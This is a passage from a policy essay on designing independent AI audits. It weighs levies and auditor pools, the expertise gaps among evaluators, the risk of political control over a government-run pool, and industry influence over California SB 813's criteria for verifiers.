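Requiring audits by law isn't enough if the law requires the wrong kind. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) discusses a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The article warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. A company can show a clean report on a minor question to customers who don't know what the auditor left out.

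### Objections to levies and pools

The direct cost of a levy would be small for the largest companies. At 0.05 percent, a company that spends $100 billion on AI would pay $50 million. Desai worries more about smaller developers, which might not be able to afford rigorous assessments. A levy based on size would spare them most of the fee, but their engineers would still spend weeks answering questions.

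BSA, a software industry group, argued that California should decide where independent verification is needed before setting up a system to regulate the verifiers. Its members would rather avoid new rules, but the point is reasonable, since a funding pool with a guaranteed income might keep paying for audits nobody uses.

Weak expertise is a bigger problem for a pool than for a company hiring its own evaluator. BSA complained that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*) that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI.

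Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because many auditors could measure the same soot. AI evaluators specialize, so a lottery might send experts on biological weapons to test whether a model deceives its developers. The lottery could include only evaluators qualified for each subject, but if only two qualify, a company has an even chance of getting the one it prefers. A larger pool would eventually attract new evaluators. In the meantime, it might be better to assign two organizations to the most important questions and compare their answers.

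Political control is the objection to a government-run pool that Americans will find hardest to answer. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, yet its plan depends on a federal clearinghouse. The White House has already stopped most public reports from the government's own AI testers. An administration that ran a pool could assign friendly auditors or delay reports about favored companies. A law could require the pool to publish how it assigns auditors and let evaluators release their own findings, but Congress could repeal it.

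Companies can also weaken a pool while others are still designing it. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know how the systems work, and competitors may expose each other's excuses, but they can also all want a cheap audit with a narrow scope. The Health Effects Institute's sponsors can say what research they need but can't choose the studies, and California could similarly let the engineers advise without giving them a vote. The state has until 2028 to set its criteria for verifiers, and some of the companies that help shape those criteria will later hire the verifiers who meet them.
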